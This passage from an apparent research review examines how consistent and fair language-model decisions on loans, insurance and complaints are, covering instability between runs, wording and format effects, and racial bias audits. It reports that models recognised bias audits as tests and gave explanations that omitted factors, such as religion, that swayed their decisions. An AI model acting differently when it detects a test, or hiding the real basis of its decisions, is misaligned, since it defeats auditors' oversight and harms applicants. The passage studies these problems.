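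The larger commercial models in Han's tests rarely changed their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from a case's usual decision once in 320 runs at temperature zero, and Claude Opus 5 did so once in 960 runs with its default settings. Opus referred a credit applicant it had approved in its other runs, citing a single late payment. Han treats the two results as proof that decisions can change, not as estimates of how often they do.

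Two other studies tested models that sort or score text. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three older OpenAI models 50 times over 50 days. When GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini labelled sentences in company reports as about the future or not, more than 92% of sentences got the same label in all 50 runs. The length of the models' summaries varied by 8% to 15% on average, but their meaning stayed very similar. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times against 28 yes-or-no criteria. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between scripts, was 0.991 out of 1.

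| Study | Model | Task | Repeats and settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | GPT-4o-mini | Remedies for complaints | 3,600 texts run again at temperature zero | 2.8% of decisions changed |
| Priest | Jev | Remedies for complaints | 1,000 texts scored twice | Most likely outcome changed in 2.5% |
| Han | Llama 3.2 3B | 32 financial cases | 5 runs each, no temperature setting | 17% of pairs of runs disagreed |
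| Han | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 financial cases | 320 runs at temperature zero | 1 run differed from the usual decision |
| Han | Claude Opus 5 | 32 financial cases | 960 runs at default settings | 1 run differed from the usual decision |
| Wang and Wang | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini | Labelling sentences | 50 runs with different seeds | Over 92% got the same label every time |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ and some cases are much easier than others. For example, Han's cases may include few borderline ones, while a real lender's applicants could include many.

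### Why instability gathers near the cutoff

Two runs on the same file disagree about 4% of the time if the applicant's chance of approval on each run is 0.98, and about 50% of the time if it is 0.55.

Suppose that on each run, 900 of a lender's applicants have a 0.98 chance of approval and 100 have a 0.55 chance. A second run would change about 35 decisions in the first group and 50 in the second. The borderline applicants are a tenth of all applicants but would account for about 58% of the changes.

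Systems that compare a score with a cutoff show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev five times on a task of marking answers against a list of criteria. The verdict changed at least once for 2.9% or 3.3% of items, depending on the question format. These items all had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. The probabilities changed much more often than the verdicts. In each question format, at most 36% of items had exactly the same probability in all five runs.

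Updating a model also mainly changes decisions for people near the cutoff. Han built a conventional credit-scoring model from real applications, then rebuilt it with more data and compared the two versions on 1,937 applicants. The decision changed for 23 applicants, all of whom had original scores within 0.0161 of a cutoff. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which turned a refusal into a referral because the cutoff was 0.55. These 23 applicants' scores moved no more than a typical applicant's.

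When a model reasons before it answers, a borderline case can be hard to spot because the final label may look near-certain on every run. Suppose the model approves Ben in 20% of the runs where its reasoning begins with his missed payment and in 90% of those where it begins with his steady job. If the two openings are equally common, his overall chance of approval is 55%, but the lender would have to run the file several times to discover this.

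### Comparison with human judgement

Human decisions vary too. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a "noise audit" at an insurance company. The company's executives wrote realistic cases, and its underwriters priced the same cases independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives expected a difference of about 10%, but the median was 55%, the gap between a quote of $9,500 and one of $16,700. For claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, the median was 43%.

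The audit compared different underwriters, so it doesn't show whether one underwriter would price the same case differently on another day. The closest equivalent for language models would be comparing several models, not running one model several times. The 55% figure also isn't comparable with the 2.8% in Priest's test, because the first is a difference in price and the second is the share of decisions that changed.

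The difference between underwriters still matters to a customer, though. If the insurer assigns files at random, the price Ben pays depends on which underwriter gets his. Replacing a team of underwriters with one model would remove that source of variation, even if the model sometimes gave different answers to the same file. But any consistent mistake the model made about people like Ben would then affect all of them.

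Studies that compare language models with underwriters or loan officers on repeated files are hard to find. Wang and Wang compared models with financial experts who had judged whether news sentences were positive, negative or neutral. The models were more consistent than the experts on over half of the sentences, and less consistent on fewer than 9%. Even where the experts disagreed significantly, the models' repeated answers agreed 97% to 98% of the time. But this compares one model's agreement with itself to agreement between different people, which favours the model. Where experts disagree, a model's identical answers may also mask real uncertainty.

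*FinResearchBench II* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, although it concerns financial reports rather than applicants. Three analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three language models from different companies judged whether reports met particular criteria. Two analysts agreed 81% of the time on average, while a model and an analyst agreed 85% of the time. The models split on 616 of the 4,052 items, and the analysts also split on 60% of those. Disagreement between models may therefore help a lender identify files that people would also find difficult.

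To compare repeat consistency directly, an insurer could have the same underwriters and a model price the same files on two dates a few months apart. It would need to change names and other incidental details for the underwriters, because someone who recognised Ben's file might repeat the earlier price.

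## Different answers to the same facts in different words

A lender's system could decline Ben and approve Ana because they worded their applications differently, even if it returned the same answer every time it processed Ben's file. The layout of the recorded facts and the lender's instructions can also affect a decision, but both are normally the same for two people who apply on the same day.

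### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest's complaints experiment gives the most detailed evidence on customers' own wording. He took real complaints from a public CFPB database and had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, rewrite each one in 36 styles without changing its facts. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. Each GPT model then decided the complaints it had rewritten, and Jev decided both sets.

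Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then fixed his hypotheses and analysis and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints to guard against chance patterns. Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles received slightly more generous outcomes, while outcomes for urban, suburban and rural styles did not detectably differ. The average gaps in payment rate were at most half a percentage point for each of the three systems. When he pooled all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high-status and low-status styles in GPT-4o-mini's decisions. Because payments were rare, this gap meant that low-status versions were about 8% less likely to receive one.

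Individual complaints were less stable than these averages suggest:

| System | Versions that received money | Two versions disagree about money | Complaints with any such disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 3.3% or 2.6% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

Jev has two figures because Priest set its cutoff to award money as often as each GPT model did on the same texts.

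GPT-5-mini's decisions disagreed more often than those of the older GPT-4o-mini. This is partly because GPT-5-mini awarded money more often, which leaves more room for disagreement. But its disagreement rate was also higher relative to what random awards would produce, at about 31% of that level compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini. Its rewrites don't seem to be the cause, since Jev's decisions were more consistent on them than on GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-5-mini reasons before it answers, so some of its disagreement may be variation between runs.

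Wording affects GPT-4o-mini's decisions beyond the variation between reruns. Rerunning identical texts changed 2.8% of its decisions, including switches between no action and a non-monetary correction. Reruns therefore changed the payment decision at most 2.8% of the time, so wording accounts for at least one percentage point of the 3.8%. This estimate is rough because the reruns covered only 100 of the complaints.

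### How much of the variation follows style

If a low-status style consistently made payment less likely, the effect should appear whichever model did the rewriting. Priest used this idea to divide up the variation in Jev's payment probability between versions of the same complaint:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Style effects that appeared with both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
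| The particular rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the permitted outcomes and run-to-run noise | 12% |

Most of the 1.6% comes from style effects that differ from one complaint to another. Consistent differences between styles explain just 0.04% of the variation. The 39% probably comes mostly from accidental phrasing, but each model wrote only one version per style, so it could also include style effects that were present in one model's version and missing from the other's.

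The 47% matters in practice because people can use chatbots to draft letters. If Ana and Ben had the same complaint but used different chatbots to write it up, they could get different answers for that reason alone.

### Why writing style affects decisions

Since 1960, linguists have studied how people react to social cues in language using matched guises, in which listeners judge speakers who express the same content in different ways. A language model learns from text in which cues such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness appear alongside other information about people, so it can also learn to associate the two.

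Priest had Jev score every version on 19 features of the writing to find out which ones mattered. The rewrites differed greatly in vocabulary, formality and grammar, but very little in the evidence cited or the harm described. He then used a statistical method to divide GPT-4o-mini's style gaps among these features. Delivery, which includes vocabulary, grammar and politeness, accounted for about seven times as much of the education gap as content did, and about four times as much of the status gap. Structure, such as a clear order of events, contributed nearly as much as delivery. A firm might defend some of the effect of structure, since a well-ordered account makes an error easier to find. The method identifies associations, so it can't show that any one feature caused the gaps.

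The education gap was also larger where the style was easy to recognise. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (a payment), the gap was 0.053 where Jev could identify the intended education level and 0.009 where the cue was ambiguous. When asked to guess the education level, GPT-4o-mini labelled 92% of the versions as college-educated, so it mostly failed to identify a difference that affected its decisions. A lender therefore can't rule out a style effect by asking the model to describe the applicant.

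Part of the effect of wording is therefore consistent in direction, and the rest is noise. The consistent part puts people who write like Ben at a small disadvantage each time they apply, while the noise can help him in one letter and hurt him in the next.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people and placed each one before a standard question, such as what starting salary a person with given qualifications should expect. They tested two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Both recommended lower salaries after conversations with non-White users than after those with White users. The largest average difference between groups was just over $400. Both models were also less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the stated facts were the same.

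These results don't isolate the effect of style, because the conversations covered different topics and some people may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues also chose medical and legal questions that the models were unsure about, so the effects may be larger on those questions than on typical ones.

The direction of an effect can change with the task, so a lender would need to test its own. Older people's conversations led to lower recommended salaries, whereas Priest's older styles received slightly more generous remedies. Kearney and colleagues also cite research in which models gave harsher criminal sentences to speakers of African American English, and other research in which dialect had no significant effect on which universities or places to live models recommended.

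### Whether the rewrites kept the facts

Priest had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare all 36 versions of each of 40 complaints with the originals. When he dropped every version that either model flagged as materially changed or whose dollar amounts differed, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Jev's fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but with so few complaints the true reduction could be much larger. The two checkers agreed only slightly more often than chance about which versions had changed, so some of the remaining versions probably still had altered facts.

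The systems did respond to facts. The difference between a strengthened and a weakened complaint was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's ratio is so high because its average style gaps were tiny. An audit that looked only at averages would have ranked it the fairest of the three, even though its individual decisions disagreed most often.

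The exact rates may not carry over to a lender or insurer. Both GPT models are small and well behind the best models of late 2026. They also wrote the 36 styles, which are stereotypes of how groups write, and none represents a dialect or a second-language speaker. The base rates in the template came from what firms reported doing, not necessarily what complainants deserved. A template without them might produce more payments and a different disagreement rate. Priest also put every complaint into one standard style, which narrowed some average gaps but did not detectably make individual decisions more stable.

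### Hardship stories under explicit rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that emotional appeals had almost no average effect when models applied explicit rules. Eight models decided nine invented cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. In one, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the correct decision was to refuse. The researchers added either a moving hardship story or a neutral passage of similar length. The stories changed the overall rate of favourable decisions by only 0.1 percentage points. Decisions differed in about 2.9% of matched pairs, sometimes favouring the version with the story and sometimes the neutral one, and some of these differences came from sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

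This result also concerns the applicant's own text, but it doesn't contradict Priest. Chun and Elkins added irrelevant content, whereas Priest reworded relevant content. Their main cases also had clear right answers, while Priest's template left the model to judge whether a remedy was warranted. In three ambiguous cases, the stories raised the rate of favourable decisions by 2.3 points, but the margin of error ran from a 2.7-point fall to a 7.1-point rise. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether stories matter when the rules leave room for judgement, such as when a lender has to weigh Ben's three weeks in hospital against a missed payment.

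### Turning a table into text

A lender's choice of layout affects every applicant. Azime and colleagues found no layout that worked best across their loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. For Ghana, one model did best with short clauses and another with an ordinary sentence. For Germany, two small models trained on financial text got the best results, with lists and very short sentences. For the United States, Google's Gemma 2 27B led in every layout tested except the ordinary sentence.

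The fairness results were just as uneven. In the default layout, one of the finance-trained models had a 13-point gap between men's and women's approval rates on the German data and a 16-point gap among applicants who deserved approval, but no gap on the US data. Llama 3 8B showed no gap in any country, but this is weak evidence of fairness because many of the models tended to give every applicant the same answer. The test sets were also small, with roughly 120 to 290 people each, so a few decisions could shift a gap by several points.

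In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) counted how many individual decisions changed with the layout, which the averages reported by Azime and colleagues don't show. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models, including Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 3,481 records from ten datasets on subjects such as blood donation. Rewriting a record as a list, as sentences or in another common format changed 12% to 21% of decisions, depending on the model and format. Changing the order of the columns, like putting Ben's rent before his income, changed 15% to 23%. By comparison, resending an identical request changed 2% to 9% of the open models' decisions.

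For every model, about a third or more of the records received a different decision under at least one rewrite of the table. Yet overall accuracy changed by less than a point for some models and by at most seven points for others. The changes mostly affected borderline records, where the original decision was about as likely to be wrong as right, so the new errors and corrections largely cancelled out. A lender that compared two layouts only on accuracy could conclude that they were interchangeable, even though many applicants would get different decisions. The size of the effect may partly depend on the starting layout, which was a bare row of numbers with the column names given separately.

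*MMTU* (2025), a large test of how well models work with tables, reported more favourable results. It found that leading models, especially those that reason, had become less sensitive to table format, although they still did worse with HTML and when the columns were shuffled. It measured overall performance, so its results don't show whether individual answers are stable. *Robustness is Important* (2025) tested TabPFN, a specialised model designed to ignore the order of rows and columns, and found that its predictions still shifted slightly when the order changed.

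### The order of the permitted answers

Many templates list the answers a model may choose from, and their order can affect the choice. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in five sets of questions. On average, this changed 5.3% of Jev's answers and 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's. GPT-6 Luna gives the same answer when a request is repeated exactly, so a lender that checked only for repeatability would have missed the problem.

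Shuffling the options changed more answers when there were more options. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it changed 4.7% of answers about customers' banking queries when there were two options and 17% when there were twenty. A choice between "approve" and "decline" may therefore be less affected by order than a choice among many risk grades or reasons for refusal. Order also mattered most when the model was least certain. Huang and colleagues measured certainty by having the model assess each option separately, and found that shuffling changed over a third of the least certain answers but only 7% of the most certain. When the model saw all the options together, the probability it gave its chosen answer was above 90% in both groups, so that probability was a poor guide to which answers would change.

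The version of GPT-6 Luna that OpenAI sells for such choices changed 23% of its decisions on records when Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the options. Nearly all the changes were to the option now listed first. A lender that used a model like that and listed "decline" first could turn away borderline applicants whom the opposite order would have approved. Priest found no general preference for the first option in another model, Jev, whose most likely outcome was the same in all six orders for 85% of texts. Order changed some of Jev's decisions without favouring either group, as its education and status gaps stayed the same. Order can also affect the results when a model ranks several applicants in one list.

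### Rewording the instructions

Early research suggested that small changes to a prompt template could greatly affect a model's accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character separating worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 percentage points, and cites a 2024 study in which formatting changes shifted it by up to 76 points.

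Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities of the permitted answers without using the model's written answer. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was about half a point.

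*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured how models choose between money now and more money later, and also found that the overall score barely changed across 36 reworded variants of the prompt. The results for loans are more mixed. Azime and colleagues found that three versions of the instructions gave similar accuracy on the US and Ghanaian data but much more variable accuracy on the German data. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* also reworded the instructions in its loan tests and found that sensitivity to the wording varied between models.

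Reversing a question may be riskier than paraphrasing it. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" take an action in a moral dilemma. Four small open models favoured the action 24% of the time with "should". With "should not", they rejected the prohibition 77% of the time. The researchers counted these rejections as favouring the action, which overstates real support. Commercial models were mostly steadier. Still, a lender may not get matching decisions from "Should we approve this loan?" and "Should we decline this loan?"

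The reassuring results on paraphrased instructions are mostly about averages. When people checked a sample of answers for Hua and colleagues, 27% of questions had been answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The scoring method that Hua and colleagues criticise resembles lending software that picks the more probable of "approve" and "decline". Sensitivity created by that method, which a researcher would treat as measurement error, could decide whether Ben gets the loan.

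## Telling random variation from discrimination

Suppose a lender's language model approves Ana and declines Ben, who is from a different ethnic group but gave the same facts in his application. Ben may suspect discrimination, but the model might have approved him on another run, or it might be reacting to his writing in a way that has nothing to do with ethnicity. He can't tell which explanation is right from one pair of decisions. Even auditors who examine thousands of decisions can mistake noise for bias, or miss bias because of the noise.

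### Counting changes and checking their direction

If an auditor changes the race listed in a set of files, some decisions will change even if race has no effect, because a model can decide the same file differently from one run to the next. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how many changes to expect. They gave language models 16 invented patient cases and ran each one up to ten times without changing a word. Two runs of their main model disagreed on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If 20% of the noisiest model's decisions changed after an auditor swapped the patients' race, that number alone would not be evidence of bias.

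A disagreement rate close to the noise level is not evidence of fairness, because a ten-point difference in two people's chances of approval adds only one point to the rate. The comparison can be even more misleading if the auditor measures the noise on only one version of the file. Suppose a model approves a file 60% of the time with one name and 70% of the time with another. Two runs with the first name disagree 48% of the time, but two runs with different names disagree only 46% of the time. An auditor who took 48% as the noise level would find no extra disagreement from changing the name, despite the ten-point gap in approval rates.

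*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average across 11 models, within a 5% allowance for noise. It takes this as a sign that developers' safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison doesn't show which group the changes favoured. If nearly all of them favoured the same group, that group would have an advantage of about two percentage points.

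McNemar's test checks whether differing decisions tend to favour one group, and it needs only one run of each version. But it can miss effects that cancel out. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different answers, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name.

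The software always took the higher-scoring answer, so sampling can't explain these 22 changes, and the names probably caused most of them. Two white names might also get different answers, so the changes alone don't show that race caused them. An auditor could check by swapping names within each group as well as between groups.

### When one group's decisions are less stable

Noise can change more decisions in one group than in another even if it affects everyone's scores equally. Zhang and Chu point out in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) that a group with a larger share of scores near the cutoff is more exposed to small changes. Suppose a software change moves scores by up to 0.02 in either direction. If 2% of one group and 6% of another are within 0.02 of the cutoff, the second group could have three times the rate of changed decisions. If the software change lowers every score,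 the group with more people just above the cutoff loses more approvals.

Zhang and Chu kept the models, files and cutoffs fixed and changed only how precisely the computer did its arithmetic. They used four public datasets, including mortgage applications from California. With one small language model, switching to a common, faster setting changed about 40 of 204,204 decisions on each of two chips. Only 38% of the people whose decision changed on either chip had it change on both.

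A coarser setting had a larger effect on a 24-billion-parameter model that predicted whether people were employed. It raised the share of people the model selected from 45% to 54% and narrowed the gap in selection rates between men and women from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The audit allowed a gap of 5 points, so the model went from failing to passing. This doesn't show that the setting made the model fairer, because the model failed again when Zhang and Chu adjusted the cutoff so that both versions selected the same number of people, and the gap was too close to the limit to tell from the sample whether the model should pass.

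Decisions can also be less stable for one group than for another even when approval rates are equal. Suppose a lender approves 70% of the applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, every applicant gets the same answer on every run. In the second, every applicant has a 0.70 chance of approval on each run. An audit of approval rates would find no gap, but a second run would change 42% of the decisions in the second group and none in the first.

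Cooper and colleagues use the term "systematic arbitrariness" for cases where retrained models disagree more about one group than another. In their income data, the models disagreed more about men, and the distance between the two sexes' self-consistency scores was 0.127, out of a maximum of about 0.5. But once they accounted for variation between retrained models, most of the standard datasets in fairness research looked close to fair, so some gaps that other researchers found in a single model may have been noise. Their work covers conventional prediction models, and the mortgage audits of language models have mostly measured average gaps, not differences in stability.

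### Mortgage audits that found large gaps

Noise can't plausibly explain the gaps in some mortgage audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues started with 1,000 real applications that US lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They made six versions of each by labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, at temperature zero, whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

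The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical files. The margin of error was about one point. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The gaps were larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, the gaps were 13.3 points for approvals and 0.47 points for interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years. In a separate set of real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so a difference in risk doesn't seem to justify the higher interest rates.

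All eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval results varied more between models. Meta's Llama 3 8B approved everyone, so it showed a gap in interest rates but not in approvals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all the white applicants but only 74% of the Black applicants. An auditor who discarded the applications without usable answers would miss that difference.

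Adding the instruction "use no bias" to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws was less effective, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the interest rate gap by about 30%.

Lenders rarely put an applicant's race in a prompt, so indirect signals are a more realistic test. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the applicant's neighbourhood as the signal. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and made a second version of each, set in a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same city region. The prompt gave the area's relative income and minority population share alongside the applicant's finances. Four small open models decided both versions at temperature zero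 and chose from nine standard reasons for each denial.

On average across states and groups, Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-area version 12.0 percentage points more often. The gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted to finance, 4.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. The largest gap was 20.6 points, in Llama 3.1's decisions on Hispanic areas in New York.

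The reasons differed even when the decisions matched. For Hispanic areas in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons when it denied the minority-area version and 2.56 when it denied the same applicant in a white area. It chose "Other", a reason an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. The finance model cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

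Instructions against bias worked less reliably than in the earlier audit. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A reminder about ECOA raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points, and Qwen also gave applicants in minority areas fewer specific reasons and chose "Other" more often. A lender can't assume that an instruction that helped one model will help another.

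These gaps may be larger than a working lender would see. The files had no credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Lenders had denied all the original applications, so the sample contained few strong applicants. Agarwal and colleagues didn't use each model's own chat format, which could have made their instructions less effective.

### An audit that found almost none

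Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave every profile 40 full names that signalled race and sex. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applications at once.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three subjects and three question formats. With that many tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so they applied a correction for multiple testing. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. The models rated credit applications with Black names 0.045 points higher than those with white names, a difference that would have looked significant in a single test.

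A study that finds no difference can rule out only differences large enough for it to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran's study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.042 points in credit ratings. For the same chance in credit rankings, the gap had to be 0.132 positions, about twice the 0.067 that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. The study could therefore have missed a penalty of 0.067 positions in credit rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran don't give a detection limit for loan approvals. To test their method, they added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

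An application's position in the list mattered about as much as the applicant's race or sex. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The study was too imprecise to show that the first effect was larger. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) found a similar pattern when 20 models chose between two people for benefits such as a mortgage or a promotion. In its tests of gender, the models picked the first person listed 57.2% of the time. If a lender shuffles the list, this advantage goes to applicants at random, but alphabetical order could repeatedly disadvantage ethnic groups whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet.

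The models also recognised when they were being tested. When four applications were identical except for names signalling different races, the models always ranked them equally. When asked to describe the request's purpose in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in a minor detail, such as a hobby, and called those sets bias tests just as often. An equal ranking in such an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants.

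The more useful rankings mixed applications of different quality, and the models described only 2% of these as bias tests. When a multiple-choice question offered "a test of fairness" as an answer, the models chose it for 70% of these rankings, but they also chose it for 74% of lists with no racial contrast, so offering the answer seems to have prompted them to choose it.

Comparing applications of different quality can also make a model appear to discriminate when it doesn't. In one of the study's side tests, the researchers accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. As a result, rewording the instructions seemed to create a gap of 0.32 rating points against Black names. The gap vanished when they compared the same applications.

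### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in several ways at once:

| Audit | Model | Signal of race | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated race | 8.5 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3 12B | Name | 0.13 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neighbourhood | 12.0 points on average |
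| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | Name | None detected |

How race is signalled has the clearest effect, because the first two rows use the same model and the same loans. Replacing the racial label with a name cut the approval gap from 8.5 to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.10 points. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. It treated Black and white names alike when Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their test on it, but it had the largest gaps in the neighbourhood audit. The two audits also differed in other ways, including whether the files contained credit scores.

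*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that, for most combinations of task and model, the model could favour Black users when race was signalled one way and white users when it was signalled another way. A test that changes only names is therefore weak evidence about a lender whose model is also given addresses or letters.

These audits don't show whether newer models are fairer. Bowen and colleagues compared several generations of models on the same files, but none was newer than 2024. In that comparison, the more advanced Claude 3 Opus had a larger approval gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. The neighbourhood audit is from 2026 but used models from 2024. None of the audits compared 2024 and 2026 models on the same files with the same signal of race. The large gaps are direct evidence about the older models and a reason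 to test newer ones.

The type of answer also matters, because a yes-or-no decision can stay the same while a price changes, as Llama 3 8B's interest rates did. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), five models assessed matched résumés and consistently gave higher salary estimates for the male version, by about 1% to 3%. Their other decisions showed no such clear pattern. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable difference between ratings and rankings, but they didn't ask for prices, so their results would be of limited use to an insurer that uses a model to set premiums.

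The strength of the files may explain some of the remaining difference. If a file is strong or weak enough, the model will make the same decision whatever the name. In the hiring part of the Vohra and Ravikiran study, the margin of error for yes-or-no decisions was about a third of a percentage point. A margin that small with so few profiles suggests that each model gave nearly every version of a profile the same answer. If the 12 lending profiles were equally clear-cut, the study provides little evidence about borderline applicants, who had the largest gaps in the GPT-4 Turbo audit. A lender should therefore test files near its own cutoff, using the signals of race that its model receives.

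### Factors the model doesn't mention

A model's explanation doesn't reliably show whether the model discriminated. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for details that changed a model's decisions but didn't appear among its stated reasons. One language model proposed details that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone. Software then added or removed each detail in up to 2,500 invented loan applications, and seven models decided on both versions. A detail counted as unmentioned if it shifted decisions in a consistent direction but the models cited it in no more than 30% of their explanations for the changed decisions.

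In one example, two applications to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It didn't mention religion in either explanation. Across the full set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

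Most of the unmentioned effects on loans favoured women or minorities, the opposite of the pattern in the mortgage audits. Five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points. A formal tone also raised approvals, by 3.3 points in Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points in Gemma 3 27B, and signs of good English raised them by up to 4.8 points. Ben's informal explanation could therefore count against him while the model's stated reasons include only his finances.

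A checking model rejected 42% of the proposed details because they would have changed more than the researchers intended, and some flawed edits probably remained. A model can also mention a trait without using it, so a lender can't treat every mention as evidence of discrimination. For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and then described them as irrelevant to the loan.

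Unequal treatment can also occur before the final decision. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, recorded more than 311,000 hiring assessments by committees of AI agents. Hiring rates were often similar for candidates with the same merits, but the agents treated those with career gaps more suspiciously, and cues about nationality or ethnic background led to unequal requests for further investigation. New instructions, such as to require job-related evidence before treating a gap as a risk, cut the researchers' combined measure of unfair treatment by 72.3% and changed the hiring rate by only 1.86 percentage points. In lending, the equivalent would be a model that approves both Ana and Ben but requires hospital records only from Ben.

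## Making a fixed model's decisions more stable

A lender that rents a language model usually can't change the model, but it can choose what text to submit, how many times to run the model, how to turn the output into a decision, and which cases to give to staff. Some of these choices make Ben's result repeatable without bringing it closer to Ana's, and majority voting can push their results further apart.

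### Fixed decoding and stored answers

With fixed decoding, the lender sets the temperature to zero, which needs no extra runs. Rounding differences can still change some outputs, but the effect on labels can be small. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times at temperature zero with three prompts. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every model and prompt.

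Fixed decoding can reduce accuracy. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), which compared models' ratings with human judgments, accuracy fell when the researchers turned sampling off.

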